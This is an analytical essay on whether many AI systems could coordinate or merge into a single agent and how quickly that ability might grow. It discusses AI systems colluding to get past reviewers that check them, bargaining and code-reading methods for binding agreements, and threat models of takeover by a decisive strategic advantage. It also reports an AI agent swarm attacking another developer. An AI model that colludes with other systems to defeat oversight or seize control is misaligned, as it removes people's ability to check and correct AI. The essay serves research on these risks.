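# Can many AI systems become one agent, and would their ability to coordinate rise gradually or suddenly?

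## The two questions and the terms they need

AI systems coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another and so reach an outcome that none would reach alone. Writers on the risks of advanced AI have long disagreed about how far this could go. Some expect capable systems to act together so closely that people would in effect face a single agent with one set of goals. Others expect something closer to an economy, in which many systems trade, compete and obstruct one another. The dispute is still mostly about future systems, but not entirely. CBS News reports in *What is an "AI swarm"?* that in the summer of 2026 a group of roughly 1,200 AI agents from OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, another AI developer.

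Matthew Barnett, who has argued about AI risk on the forum LessWrong for years, expects the transition to advanced AI to be "more diffuse and incremental" than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants AI development shut down, seems to imagine. He makes a similar argument against the claim that AI systems will coordinate so well that they choose to "merge" into one agent. He says that the ability to coordinate is a continuous variable that will rise gradually, that nobody should expect it to be close to infinite at the outset, and that current systems cannot merge. A commenter replied that sufficiently advanced systems could still act like a single agent, and asked why the ability would have to be infinite at the start. The commenter added that the poor coordination of today's systems does not show that later ones will also coordinate poorly.

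Both can be right, because they are answering different questions. The commenter's point is about whether many systems could end up amounting to one agent, while Barnett's is about whether the ability to act as one rises gradually or suddenly. A gradual rise could still end in a harmful single agent, but it would leave people time to respond. Barnett argued that if the ability grows by increments, people will see agency concentrating and can pull back before the harm becomes extreme.

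### One model, many instances

Suppose a firm gives all its software projects to a hundred instances of one language model. An *instance* is a running copy of a model with its own task and context.

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, and a program that uses them to compute how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is, given the text so far. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. To produce an answer, the program picks the next piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and computes again. The text so far, called the context, includes the instructions, any documents, everything the model has already written and, if it can use tools, their output, such as the error message from a failed test. A server can load the weights once and run many instances of the model side by side, each with its own separate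 context. When demand grows, the operator loads the same weights on more servers.

The instances therefore share what training put into the weights, but by default nothing that has happened since. If one of them discovers that the payment module fails on leap days, the other ninety-nine lack this information until something copies it into their contexts, such as a message, a shared file, or a comment in the code. The discovery does not change the weights, so it is lost with the context unless the instance has recorded it elsewhere. The instances also diverge as they work, because their tasks differ and each next piece of text is usually chosen partly by chance.

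A developer's blog post, *when your agents start breaking each others code*, describes a small case of this kind. On a day with 38 sets of changes to the code of a system called Authexis, two coding agents worked in parallel on different issues that touched the same function. Each added code that made the function write its data to two places. The doubled updates locked the database and hung the system. Both agents had followed their instructions, but neither had any information about the other's change. One engineer making both edits would probably have remembered the first while making the second. This is a single anecdote, but it shows why a common origin alone does not turn several running systems into one.

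### The terms

An *agent* is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by assuming that it has goals and picks actions to reach them. (The software industry uses "AI agent" more loosely, for a model that can use tools and work through many steps.) For example, an instance whose task is to make a failing test pass reads the error, edits the code, runs the test and tries something else if the test fails again. Somebody who knows the goal can predict much of this without knowing the model's weights.

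The first question can be answered because the definition applies at any scale. We can test whether a single set of goals predicts what all hundred instances do together, and whether it predicts this better than a hundred separate sets would. An effective agent needs goals, some grasp of its situation, a way of planning and the means to act, but no single instance has to have all four. In the firm, one instance could draw up plans while sixty write code and a few watch the servers.

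An agent is *coherent* if its parts and its choices over time serve one consistent set of goals and do not work against each other. Coherence is different from capability. A company with a hundred thousand employees can do far more than it could with ten, but it may well be less coherent. Avoiding self-sabotage is also a weaker condition than sharing a goal. The firm's instances might learn never to break each other's code and still share no goal beyond completing their assigned tickets. Barnett rejects the view that a future AI would be a "unified and coherent decision agent" with long-term values of its own. He draws a similar contrast between such an agent and things like the economy or Microsoft, which he treats as collections of entities or tools that share knowledge and work together on a wide scale.

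In the firm, *coordination* might be two instances agreeing on which of them will edit the billing code and then keeping to that agreement. *Coordination ability* covers how many systems can act together, how hard a task they can manage, how much overhead they need, and how reliably they keep to what they agreed. These need not rise together. A hundred instances might divide up routine bug fixes with almost no overhead and still fail at a joint redesign.

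Some of the coordination may also come from outside the group. In *Genie Lessons*, the programmer Kent Beck argues that multi-agent swarms often shift the work of coordinating from the system to the engineer. When that happens, a smooth release by a hundred instances is weak evidence of their own ability to coordinate, since a person may have assigned the tasks and resolved conflicts.

Systems show *correlated behaviour* when they act alike because their makers built them alike, without adjusting to one another. This is easy to mistake for coordination. If all hundred instances pick the same insecure software library, their shared weights are enough to explain it, though an auditor might suspect a plan. One way to tell the difference is to change what a few instances do and see whether the rest adapt, as they would if they were coordinating.

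*Merging* is the strongest form of union, in which separate systems replace themselves with, or bind themselves to, one system that pursues a compromise of their goals. If half the instances had come to favour speed and half reliability, they would merge by handing their work to a successor that weighed the two in agreed proportions. Discussions of merging usually express the goals as *utility functions*, rules that give each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. According to *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, AI systems able to combine their utility functions would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Engineers also use "merging" to mean combining the weights of two models into one file. That is routine today, but it does not ensure that the result pursues a compromise between two sets of goals, so we can infer little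 from it about merging as defined here.

A *group agent* is a collective that acts on its own goals and beliefs while its members remain distinct. A company may be one. The hundred instances might form a group agent without merging. If they chose their projects by vote and each then carried out the result, the group could stick to a plan that few of its members would have picked. Philosophers have proposed tests for when such a collective should count as an agent.

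The popular word "swarm" conflates several of these notions. CBS News defines a swarm as a group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal, which requires only coordination. In the same article, David Krueger, a safety researcher who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, compares a swarm to a beehive and suggests that the bees may be better viewed as having "one single mind", which the CBS definition does not require.

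Finally, one or more AI systems have a *decisive strategic advantage* if they could take control from humanity by trying, whether or not they ever try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of this advantage. A hundred instances working on billing code in a software firm don't have it. The concern is about far more capable systems, in far greater numbers, with access to more important things.

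### Four combinations

Neither question settles the other, as a few imagined years at the firm will show.

If the instances do come to act as one, they might get there gradually or suddenly. In a gradual rise, pairs of them might avoid each other's edits in the first year, teams of ten might keep to a common plan in the second, and by the fourth all hundred might follow one plan that they drew up themselves. In a sudden rise, they might coordinate badly for three years, until somebody gives them a shared memory and a way to make promises that the others can verify, and within a week they are working to a single plan.

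Even if the instances never became one agent, their coordination could still improve, either gradually or suddenly. They might duplicate less work each quarter while those serving rival clients kept pursuing those clients' interests. Or a new shared message board might end their clashes overnight and leave them with as many separate aims as before.

"Gradual" is also ambiguous. A rise spread over many versions of a model may still be quick in calendar time if new versions arrive every few weeks. A smooth rise in coordination ability can also produce a sudden change in results. For example, if a release works only when all hundred instances follow the same interface, it fails whether fifty comply or ninety-nine do. A *threshold* is a value of some steadily changing quantity at which the behaviour of the whole system changes sharply.

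### What hangs on the answers

One way to oversee AI systems is to have some of them check others. The firm might have ten instances review the code of the other ninety, or use a rival developer's model instead. The review is useful only as long as the reviewers do not side with the systems they review. If the systems on both sides amount to one agent, that agent is reviewing its own work.

The same goes for competition on a larger scale. Barnett observes that no single unified agent has yet won control over everything, despite advances in technology, and he expects competition to keep preventing it. The one plausible exception he mentions is the human species, which dominates the other animals, though he doubts that it is well described as a unified agent. That exception deserves more weight than he gives it, because it suggests that many separate agents can push others aside without becoming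 one. Spain and England, for example, quarrelled while both were taking land in the Americas. So if the answer to the first question is that AI systems will stay separate, they may still check one another, but people are not guaranteed to benefit.

The answer to the second question affects how much warning the firm would get. If the ability to act together rises gradually, the firm may catch five instances covering for each other's mistakes well before a hundred do it, and can then cut the channels between them. If it rises suddenly, the first sign may be a fully formed coalition. Even a gradual rise helps only if somebody is watching for it and people are willing to accept the remedy. Governments have had decades of warning about climate change, for example, but have not stopped it.

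The worst combination is a sudden rise in the ability to coordinate that ends in one agent, because people would lose both the warning and any checks the systems might have placed on each other. If a gradual rise led to one agent, people would lose those checks but could see it happening. If the systems remained many, a sudden rise could still catch people unprepared, but some systems might have reasons to resist the others.

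There are four positions on these questions, and some of them are compatible. The first is that sufficiently capable AI systems will coordinate so well, perhaps by merging, that humanity will in effect face one agent. The second, Barnett's, is that coordination improves gradually, so people would notice any concentration of agency early enough to reverse it. The third is that many AI systems will remain separate. The fourth is that a group of AI systems can itself become an agent while each member remains distinct.

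## The case that capable AI systems will act as one agent

The best-known version of this view is in *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The post lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In item 34, he imagines twenty superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any person), each with a different utility function. He thinks the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is that they cooperate with each other and not with humanity, partly because people cannot reason reliably about the code of such systems and so cannot take part in their agreements. In item 35, he makes the stronger claim that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent", even if people imagine that they are playing the agents off against each other.

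In Yudkowsky's example, one AI system designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. Another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer can commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through, which gives the checker a reason not to report the design, even though it has no use for staples. The designer doesn't have to know that this checker wants paperclips. The checker only has to verify that the commitment is real, which Yudkowsky says a human-level intelligence could not do. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code of a new superintelligence in its plans. The superintelligence will divide the universe between the designer and the checker, and the checker can recognise the code although people cannot.

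Wei Dai had earlier reached a similar view by considering how easily AI systems could coordinate. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he expects them to coordinate more easily than people do and on a larger scale, and he draws two conclusions. One is a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who compares living in an age of highly capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly want neighbours who obey the law and respect property. Hanson argues that people can live comfortably on their savings if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, which would be a reason to help today's legal institutions survive. Dai replies that this effort would probably be wasted if AI systems can merge.

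Many researchers want AI systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that they let people shut them down or change them. Dai also worries that corrigible systems would be less competitive than rivals that can combine. A corrigible system seemingly could not merge with one that resists shutdown, because the result would have to both allow and resist shutdown. But the same incompatibility would make a corrigible system a poor partner in a conspiracy, which its overseers might welcome. Whether the incompatibility is a weakness or a protection depends on how strong the other systems already are.

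Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a September 2025 book with Nate Soares, the institute's president. Its main claim, according to *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (AI Frontiers, 2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The book's online supplement is more cautious than the list about how many AI systems there will be. Its page *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* treats it as a "hard call" whether a single AI will dominate. A footnote on that page counts any amount of powerful machinery as one AI if it "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows". Two companies that quietly split a market would nearly pass that test, even though each wants the profits for itself. So part of the dispute over whether AI systems will be one agent is about how much unity "one agent" requires.

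Another page of the supplement, *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, says it hardly matters whether one AI or a collection of AIs carries out a plan to empower itself at humanity's expense. That may be true for the people who lose, but it matters a lot to anyone trying to stop the plan, because the members of a collection can come into conflict with each other.

AI systems could act as one agent in three largely separate ways. Systems with different goals might make and enforce agreements. Copies of one model might work together because they start with the same dispositions. Separately trained models might be so similar that they act alike without any agreement.

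### Deals between systems with different goals

Suppose several developers have each built a superintelligence, none of these systems cares about people, and each wants something different. People hold resources that all the systems could use. If the systems fight over these resources, they waste some of them. If one system sides with people, it has to leave people a share. Each system would be better off if they all agreed to take everything and divide it, so they will make that agreement, provided each can be confident the others will keep it.

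The book's supplement suggests that AI systems might gain this confidence by inspecting each other's minds for honesty, redesigning themselves so that other systems can read them easily, or jointly overseeing the construction of a third system that represents them all. People could not join because they could not propose a trustworthy design or tell a fair one from a swindle. A system that robbed people would not lose the trust of other systems by doing so. In the supplement's analogy, nobody regards a man as a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn.

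Misaligned AI systems that were helping people build an aligned superintelligence would have the strongest motive to collude when the work was almost done, because finishing it would mean giving up their last chance at power. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* illustrates this with a city of feuding sociopaths ruled by a few children. The children ask the sociopaths to complete a ritual that will make the children rulers forever. The sociopaths might put up with the children for years, but they would look hardest for a way to collude when the ritual was nearly finished.

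One version of the argument makes less exotic assumptions. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* describes a tribe in the path of two industrial nations that hate each other more than they care about the tribe. A member of the tribe offers to lead one nation into a trap in return for protection from the other. But the two nations meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe, so they have more chances to negotiate. The nation that received the offer hints at it to get better terms, its rival makes a better one, and the two settle at the tribe's expense despite having no loyalty to each other. Real outcomes have varied more than this story allows. Siam, for example, kept its independence between British and French colonies, though it gave up territory to both.

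The weak point is enforcement, since a deal can benefit all its parties and still collapse because each would do better by cheating. One reader objected to Dai that AI systems may find enforcement harder than people do, because a program that can copy itself anywhere might break its word and disappear, while a person's body makes it difficult to hide from punishment. AI systems may also differ from each other more than people do, which would make them harder for one another to predict. Even *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* concedes, in a footnote, that each system might try to sabotage the jointly built successor in its own favour. It replies that people sometimes manage comparable projects, such as international treaties. But states that sign a treaty remain separate, so the comparison is better support for a lasting alliance than for a single agent.

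To verify another system's goals, an AI system must be able to read them out of a neural network, which people cannot yet do reliably. Until AI systems can, they have the same problem with each other that people have with them. Yudkowsky's own example excludes human-level intelligences, which suggests a period in which overseers could still use one system to check another. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) similarly observes that the US constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude.

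### Copies of one model

Systems that start with the same goals have less to bargain over. Instances of a model share its weights, so they all start with whatever dispositions training produced. A developer can also change all the instances together by replacing the weights on its servers with a new version. If training has produced a harmful goal, thousands of instances may have it from the start. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no more capable than people could still defeat humanity if they quickly came to rival it in numbers and resources. The essay compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who attack over the internet.

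This argument is too quick, because instances with the same dispositions can have different aims. Suppose one instance of a model acts for the buyer of a house and another acts for the seller. Both are disposed to get the best price for their client, so they work against each other. Copies would share an aim only if training gave them a goal that doesn't refer to the instance's own task, such as increasing the number of paperclips in the world, and that goal outweighed their instructions.

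An experiment with simulated prediction markets shows how alike copies of a model are and how easily instructions can divide them. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model answered 50 yes-or-no questions. Averaging ten forecasts usually helps because the errors partly cancel, but these agents tended to be wrong together. If the errors of *n* forecasters correlate at ρ, the group is worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, which falls from *n* to 1 as ρ rises from 0 to 1. Errors from separate runs of the same model correlated at 0.68 on average, so the ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

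The experimenters also told some agents to bet against the truth, and those agents' errors correlated at −0.33 with the honest agents' errors. This opposition is unsurprising because the experimenters asked for it, but it means that a few words in the context were enough to make copies work against each other. The result doesn't settle whether some deeper goal could survive under both sets of instructions, though both groups followed their prompts, so they evidently still shared a disposition to do that.

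The hack that OpenAI's agents carried out this year provides a small piece of evidence about copies with more freedom. Goedecke's *Help peer* quotes the working notes of one agent that had received a request from another: "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit." The agent then considered that the group might find a route that all could use if somebody had the time. Goedecke takes this as a sign that instances do not treat each other's tasks as their own. This is one line from one agent, and the agent did find a reason to help, but it would not have needed to look for one if it had seen the other's task as its own.

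Developers might be able to train a model whose copies all identify with each other. Goedecke doubts that developers are heading that way, because current training makes models better at pursuing a goal within a single conversation, and most teams of instances have a boss and subordinates. He also thinks such a model would be vulnerable to someone who posed as another instance and persuaded it that it already believed something.

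Shared weights also help developers control their systems. If a developer finds a harmful disposition in one instance, the others probably have it too, and one round of training may correct every copy. If the systems had been built separately, the developer would have to search each one.

### Models that resemble each other

Separately trained models share no weights, but they might still come to reason alike. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* also presents the boldest form of this idea. It assumes that biases vary from thinker to thinker, and that better thinkers are more alike because there is only one reality to be right about. Superintelligences would therefore reason in nearly the same way, so each could predict the others from its own reasoning, and they could conspire without exchanging a message.

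Even if good reasoning converges, AI systems can still have different goals. Two strong chess programs may choose the same move in almost any position, yet each plays to beat the other. The essay accepts this and argues that the systems could use their predictions of each other to reach a bargain without communicating. But then their similarity only helps them make a deal, and the deal is safe only if they are similar enough to rule out betrayal.

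Current models often give similar answers to open-ended requests. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored the similarity of answers by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Identical texts score 1. When one model answered one request 50 times, the average similarity among the answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a self-help page, produced the same nine words.

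These scores are less striking than they look. Jiang and colleagues' reference point was answers to unrelated requests, which score only about 0.1. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains. Neither team had a human baseline. In the newer study, 80% of the answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity, and the models may only be imitating them. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the request could cut the share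 of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, which makes the resemblance look more like a habit than a common purpose.

Shared mistakes are better evidence that models are alike than shared phrasing is, because two models can agree on a correct answer simply because it is correct. The evidence from shared mistakes is mixed. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind forecast 568 events, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, though some of the outcomes may have been in the training data. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, but an average of 0.90 among a group of less accurate models.

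A common developer makes models somewhat more alike, but not by much. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers of 105 models, 93 of which had another model from the same developer in the sample. Of those 93, 56 were most similar to a model from their own developer, compared with about 43 expected by chance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how similarly models worded their explanations, and found a score of 0.509 for models from the same developer and 0.481 for models from different ones. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a Gemma model and a Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. An overseer who picks a reviewer from another company may therefore gain less independence than expected.

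All such figures depend on how much agreement we would expect from unconnected models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that both pass easy questions and fail hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if neither has influenced the other.

Little of this evidence concerns goals. The closest comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which compared the default answers of 21 models with human preferences. In most languages the models expressed mainly secular and self-expression values, while people within each country disagreed widely. In Hindi, some models switched to more traditional answers. A goal that changes with the language of the question would be a poor basis for worldwide coordination. But a model's survey answers may be weak evidence of what it would do with real power.

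So the evidence supports a narrower worry, that a reviewing model with the same blind spots as the model it reviews will miss the same dangerous flaw. This correlated behaviour can defeat a safety check just as collusion can, but it would not be enough for a plan that required the models to respond to each other.

### The tiger and the hunter-gatherers

A commenter under Dai's post argues from history instead. A tiger that pounces on the smallest member of a band of hunter-gatherers cannot understand why the others risk their lives to attack it when their companion is already dead. Hunter-gatherers who destroy a farming village are equally surprised when thousands of farmers spend years preparing an expedition against them. The peoples Europeans colonised watched the European powers constantly fight each other and still divide up whole continents. The commenter expects AI systems with different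 designs, goals and owners to surprise people in the same way by coordinating, possibly while competing fiercely with each other.

None of these groups became a single agent, and the commenter notes that they could not keep the peace among themselves. The analogy therefore gives little support to the claim that AI systems would merge or share a goal.

Some animals have done better than the tiger. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* mentions cats, which get people to feed them, pet them and often pay for their medical care. Cats get this care largely because people happen to like them. People could count on similar treatment from AI systems only if the systems already cared about them, and proponents of the one-agent view expect that the systems won't.

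The analogy is more useful on speed. Human coordination grew over many thousands of years, through language, trade, writing and organised armies, and most generations would have noticed little change. The outcome was still decisive for the tiger, which could neither follow the trend nor do anything about it. Coordination can therefore rise gradually for those who take part in it and still leave outsiders no chance to respond. This is a problem for Barnett's argument that a gradual rise would give people time to pull back, because time helps only those who can understand what is happening and act on it.

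People are better placed than the tiger in both respects. They build the AI systems, can read many of the messages that pass between them, and can retrain or disconnect them. Outsiders who understood a threat have sometimes caught up with it. In the nineteenth century, Japan copied Western armies and institutions within a few decades and escaped colonisation. But Japan's rivals were human, so it could study and adopt their methods. People may have less time with AI systems, and they could not adopt a form of coordination that depends on reading another mind's code.

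## How AI systems could merge or bind themselves to agreements

Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), an early message to a mailing list, starts with two companies that could gain by working together. If they trade, they have to negotiate terms, enforce contracts and accept that each may hide information from the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have to keep managers and staff working for the new owners, which costs money for as long as the company exists. Two AI systems would face the same choice, but Dai thinks merging would suit them much better. They could build a third system that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and hand it everything they own and know. Each would have to check the new system only while they were building it, because a system built to pursue the agreed goal needs no supervision afterwards. Dai suggests that any society of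 AI systems might voluntarily merge into one agent in this way.

The plan has to solve two separate problems, bargaining and enforcement. The systems have to settle on one of the many compromises that would be better for both than fighting. Each system then needs a reason to keep the agreement once the other has given something up. Two heirs, for example, may agree at once on how to divide a house and still not trust each other to honor the agreement.

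### Choosing a compromise

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, compete for one unit of resources, and each values resources in proportion to how much it gets. A war would destroy 0.2 of the unit and leave the rest to the winner. A would win with probability 0.6, so war is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A on average and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. Both would do better by splitting the unit peacefully if A's share were between 0.48 and 0.68, since B would then get more than 0.32.

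The best-known rule for picking a point in such a range, from the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If A's share is *x*, the product is (*x* − 0.48)(0.68 − *x*), which is largest halfway between the two limits, at *x* = 0.58. So A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.42, and each is 0.1 better off than it would be after a war. But A and B don't have to use this rule. A might announce that it will accept nothing below 0.65 and wait.

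The range can also vanish if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, while B puts its own at 0.6. War now looks worth 0.56 to A and 0.48 to B. These add up to more than the whole unit, so no split satisfies both. They could settle the disagreement by showing each other their evidence, but A may be confident because it has a secret weapon that works only while B doesn't know about it. B could promise A a larger share if a joint inspection confirms the weapon. A would then have to trust the inspection, and even asking for one would reveal to B that there is something to find.

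Bargaining also gives each side a reason to make threats. Suppose B builds a weapon that would make war destroy 0.5 of the unit instead of 0.2, without changing the odds. War is now worth 0.3 to A and 0.2 to B, and Nash's rule gives A 0.55 and B 0.45. B has gained 0.03 by making war worse for both. AI systems that expect to bargain therefore have a reason to arm first, which wastes some of what a deal should save. Defenders of merging reply that capable systems could work out what each would build and agree directly to the resulting terms. This would save the resources spent on weapons, but it would still reward B for being able to make the threat, and there is no accepted line between hard bargaining and extortion.

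### From a bargain to a shared goal

Dai's weighted average has a basis in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state it for a machine that acts on behalf of several parties. A plan is *Pareto-optimal* if no other plan would make one party better off without making another worse off. If the parties hold the same beliefs about the world, then every Pareto-optimal plan maximises

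*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

for some fixed weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the parties' utility functions. So if A and B reach a compromise that wastes nothing, a successor with a single utility function could carry it out.

The theorem does not determine which weights they should use. They cannot just agree to count equally, because utility has no natural unit. A could multiply all its utilities by ten, behave as before, and count for ten times as much in the sum. Nash's rule avoids this problem, because rescaling one side's utilities does not change which outcome has the largest product. The weights therefore have to come out of the bargaining.

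In the example, no weights reproduce the bargain. A's utility is *x* and B's is 1 − *x*, so the successor would maximise *wx* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*). It would give everything to A if *w* is above one half and everything to B if *w* is below one half. At exactly one half, it has no preference among the splits, so it has no reason to choose 0.58.

A and B could avoid this problem with a lottery. While building the successor, they would randomly choose whether it serves A alone, with probability 0.58, or B alone, with probability 0.42. Each gets its share on average, although one ends up with nothing. They don't need a lottery if their goals have diminishing returns, so that the first tenth of the unit matters more to them than the last. For example, if each valued its share at the square root of its size, Nash's rule would give A about 0.59, and a successor with weights of about 0.55 and 0.45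 would choose that split. Yudkowsky's staple and paperclip maximisers would probably need the lottery, because a system that wants as many paperclips as possible values the last one as much as the first.

Harsanyi's theorem also requires the parties to agree on the probabilities, and Critch and Russell give an example of how it fails when they don't. A robot is about to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this. But a robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities will not do it, because the colour doesn't affect how much either of them values the cake. Dai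 had proposed, in an aside, averaging the parties' beliefs as well as their utilities. That would not help here, because once the robot has seen the cake, its earlier beliefs about the colour no longer matter.

The general solution is to let the weights change. Each time the successor observes something, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to the observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose A and B start with weights of one half each, and an event occurs to which A had given a probability of 0.8 and B only 0.4. The products are 0.4 and 0.2, so the new weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If a second event occurs to which A and B had again given 0.8 and 0.4, the weights become 4/5 and 1/5. The party that predicts better gains influence, and both accept this at the start because each expects to predict better.

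If A understands the world better than B does, B's goals may end up counting for almost nothing in a system that B helped to build, which could be a bad surprise for B. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a contract is useful only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after the bets implicit in their differing beliefs are settled. Their result assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still sees no reason to change its mind. AI systems that had pooled all their evidence might have few such disagreements left, in which case the weights on their goals would hardly change.

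### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose A and B have agreed on shares of 0.58 and 0.42. As long as the odds stay the same, neither gains by attacking. But if A uses its share to arm and raises its chance of winning above 0.725, war becomes worth more to A than the deal. The lottery is even more fragile, because the loser gets nothing by honouring the result and could still go to war. If B foresees all this, it may refuse to sign. People often rely on courts in this situation, but AI systems without a court might instead read each other's code.

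The standard setting for studying this is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each.

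Now suppose that each player is a program that receives the other program's code before it chooses. A simple program could cooperate if the other's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies of it will cooperate, and neither player can do better by switching to a different program. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) observes, adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. A program could instead run the other one to see what it does, but if both try this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end.

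Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a program called FairBot that avoids both problems. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their code. They cooperate, for the following reason:

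1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P has a proof, then each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, and so each will cooperate.
2. "If P has a proof, then P is true" therefore follows from the code of the two programs, and the proof system that they use can prove it.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that whenever such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.
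4. So P has a proof. Both programs find it, provided that they search for long enough, and both cooperate.

Step 3 is easier to accept in reverse. A proof system cannot prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" unless it can already prove the statement itself. The FairBots' code is unusual because it lets the system prove that conditional for P.

As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because there is no proof that such a program will cooperate. FairBots written in different programming languages can also cooperate with each other. But FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider wasteful. So they designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with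 FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates. Being trustworthy is therefore not enough to earn PrudentBot's cooperation, which would be bad for people if AI systems treated them the same way.

A program's default also matters when it can search only for proofs up to a certain length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, compare a program that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The two programs are mirror images, so they must make opposite moves when they play each other. No opponent can exploit the first program, so it must be the one that defects, and the second loses by cooperating. Duclaux and colleagues used software to check this proof and many others.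 They proved theorems about what the programs would do because running the searches is impractical.

Reading each other's code also doesn't guarantee that programs will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues looked for equilibria among eight such programs, meaning combinations in which neither player gains by switching to another program. Both players always cooperated in some equilibria and always defected in others, and in one they both cooperated with probability 11/18. The programs cooperated more when Duclaux and colleagues let them learn more about each other. These were very simple programs, but the result suggests that overseers could make collusion harder by limiting what AI systems can find out about each other.

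Simulation can replace proof if a program sometimes cooperates without checking what the other program does. Suppose it does so 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about a hundred steps on average. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this simple method fails with more than two players. With three, each simulation starts almost two new ones on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially. The claim that AI systems will act as one agent usually concerns many systems, so a method that works only for pairs gives that claim little support.

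### Tests with language models

Before language models, programs were poor at using each other's code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls an open tournament in 2013 in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models can read code and judge it without proving anything, which makes using another system's code more practical but less reliable.

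*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could read the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% accuracy when the code's class names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models would probably do better, but an AI shouldn't enter a very high-stakes agreement based on a reading of its partner's code that is wrong about one time in six.

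Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read each other's code. Between rounds, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and could revise its own. Agents instructed to deceive sometimes wrote code mainly to mislead its reader, but this did not earn them much more than their opponents. The programs analysed each other's code most in the first round. After that, the agents mostly adapted to what they had already seen of their opponents, which is closer to ordinary reciprocity than to a binding commitment.

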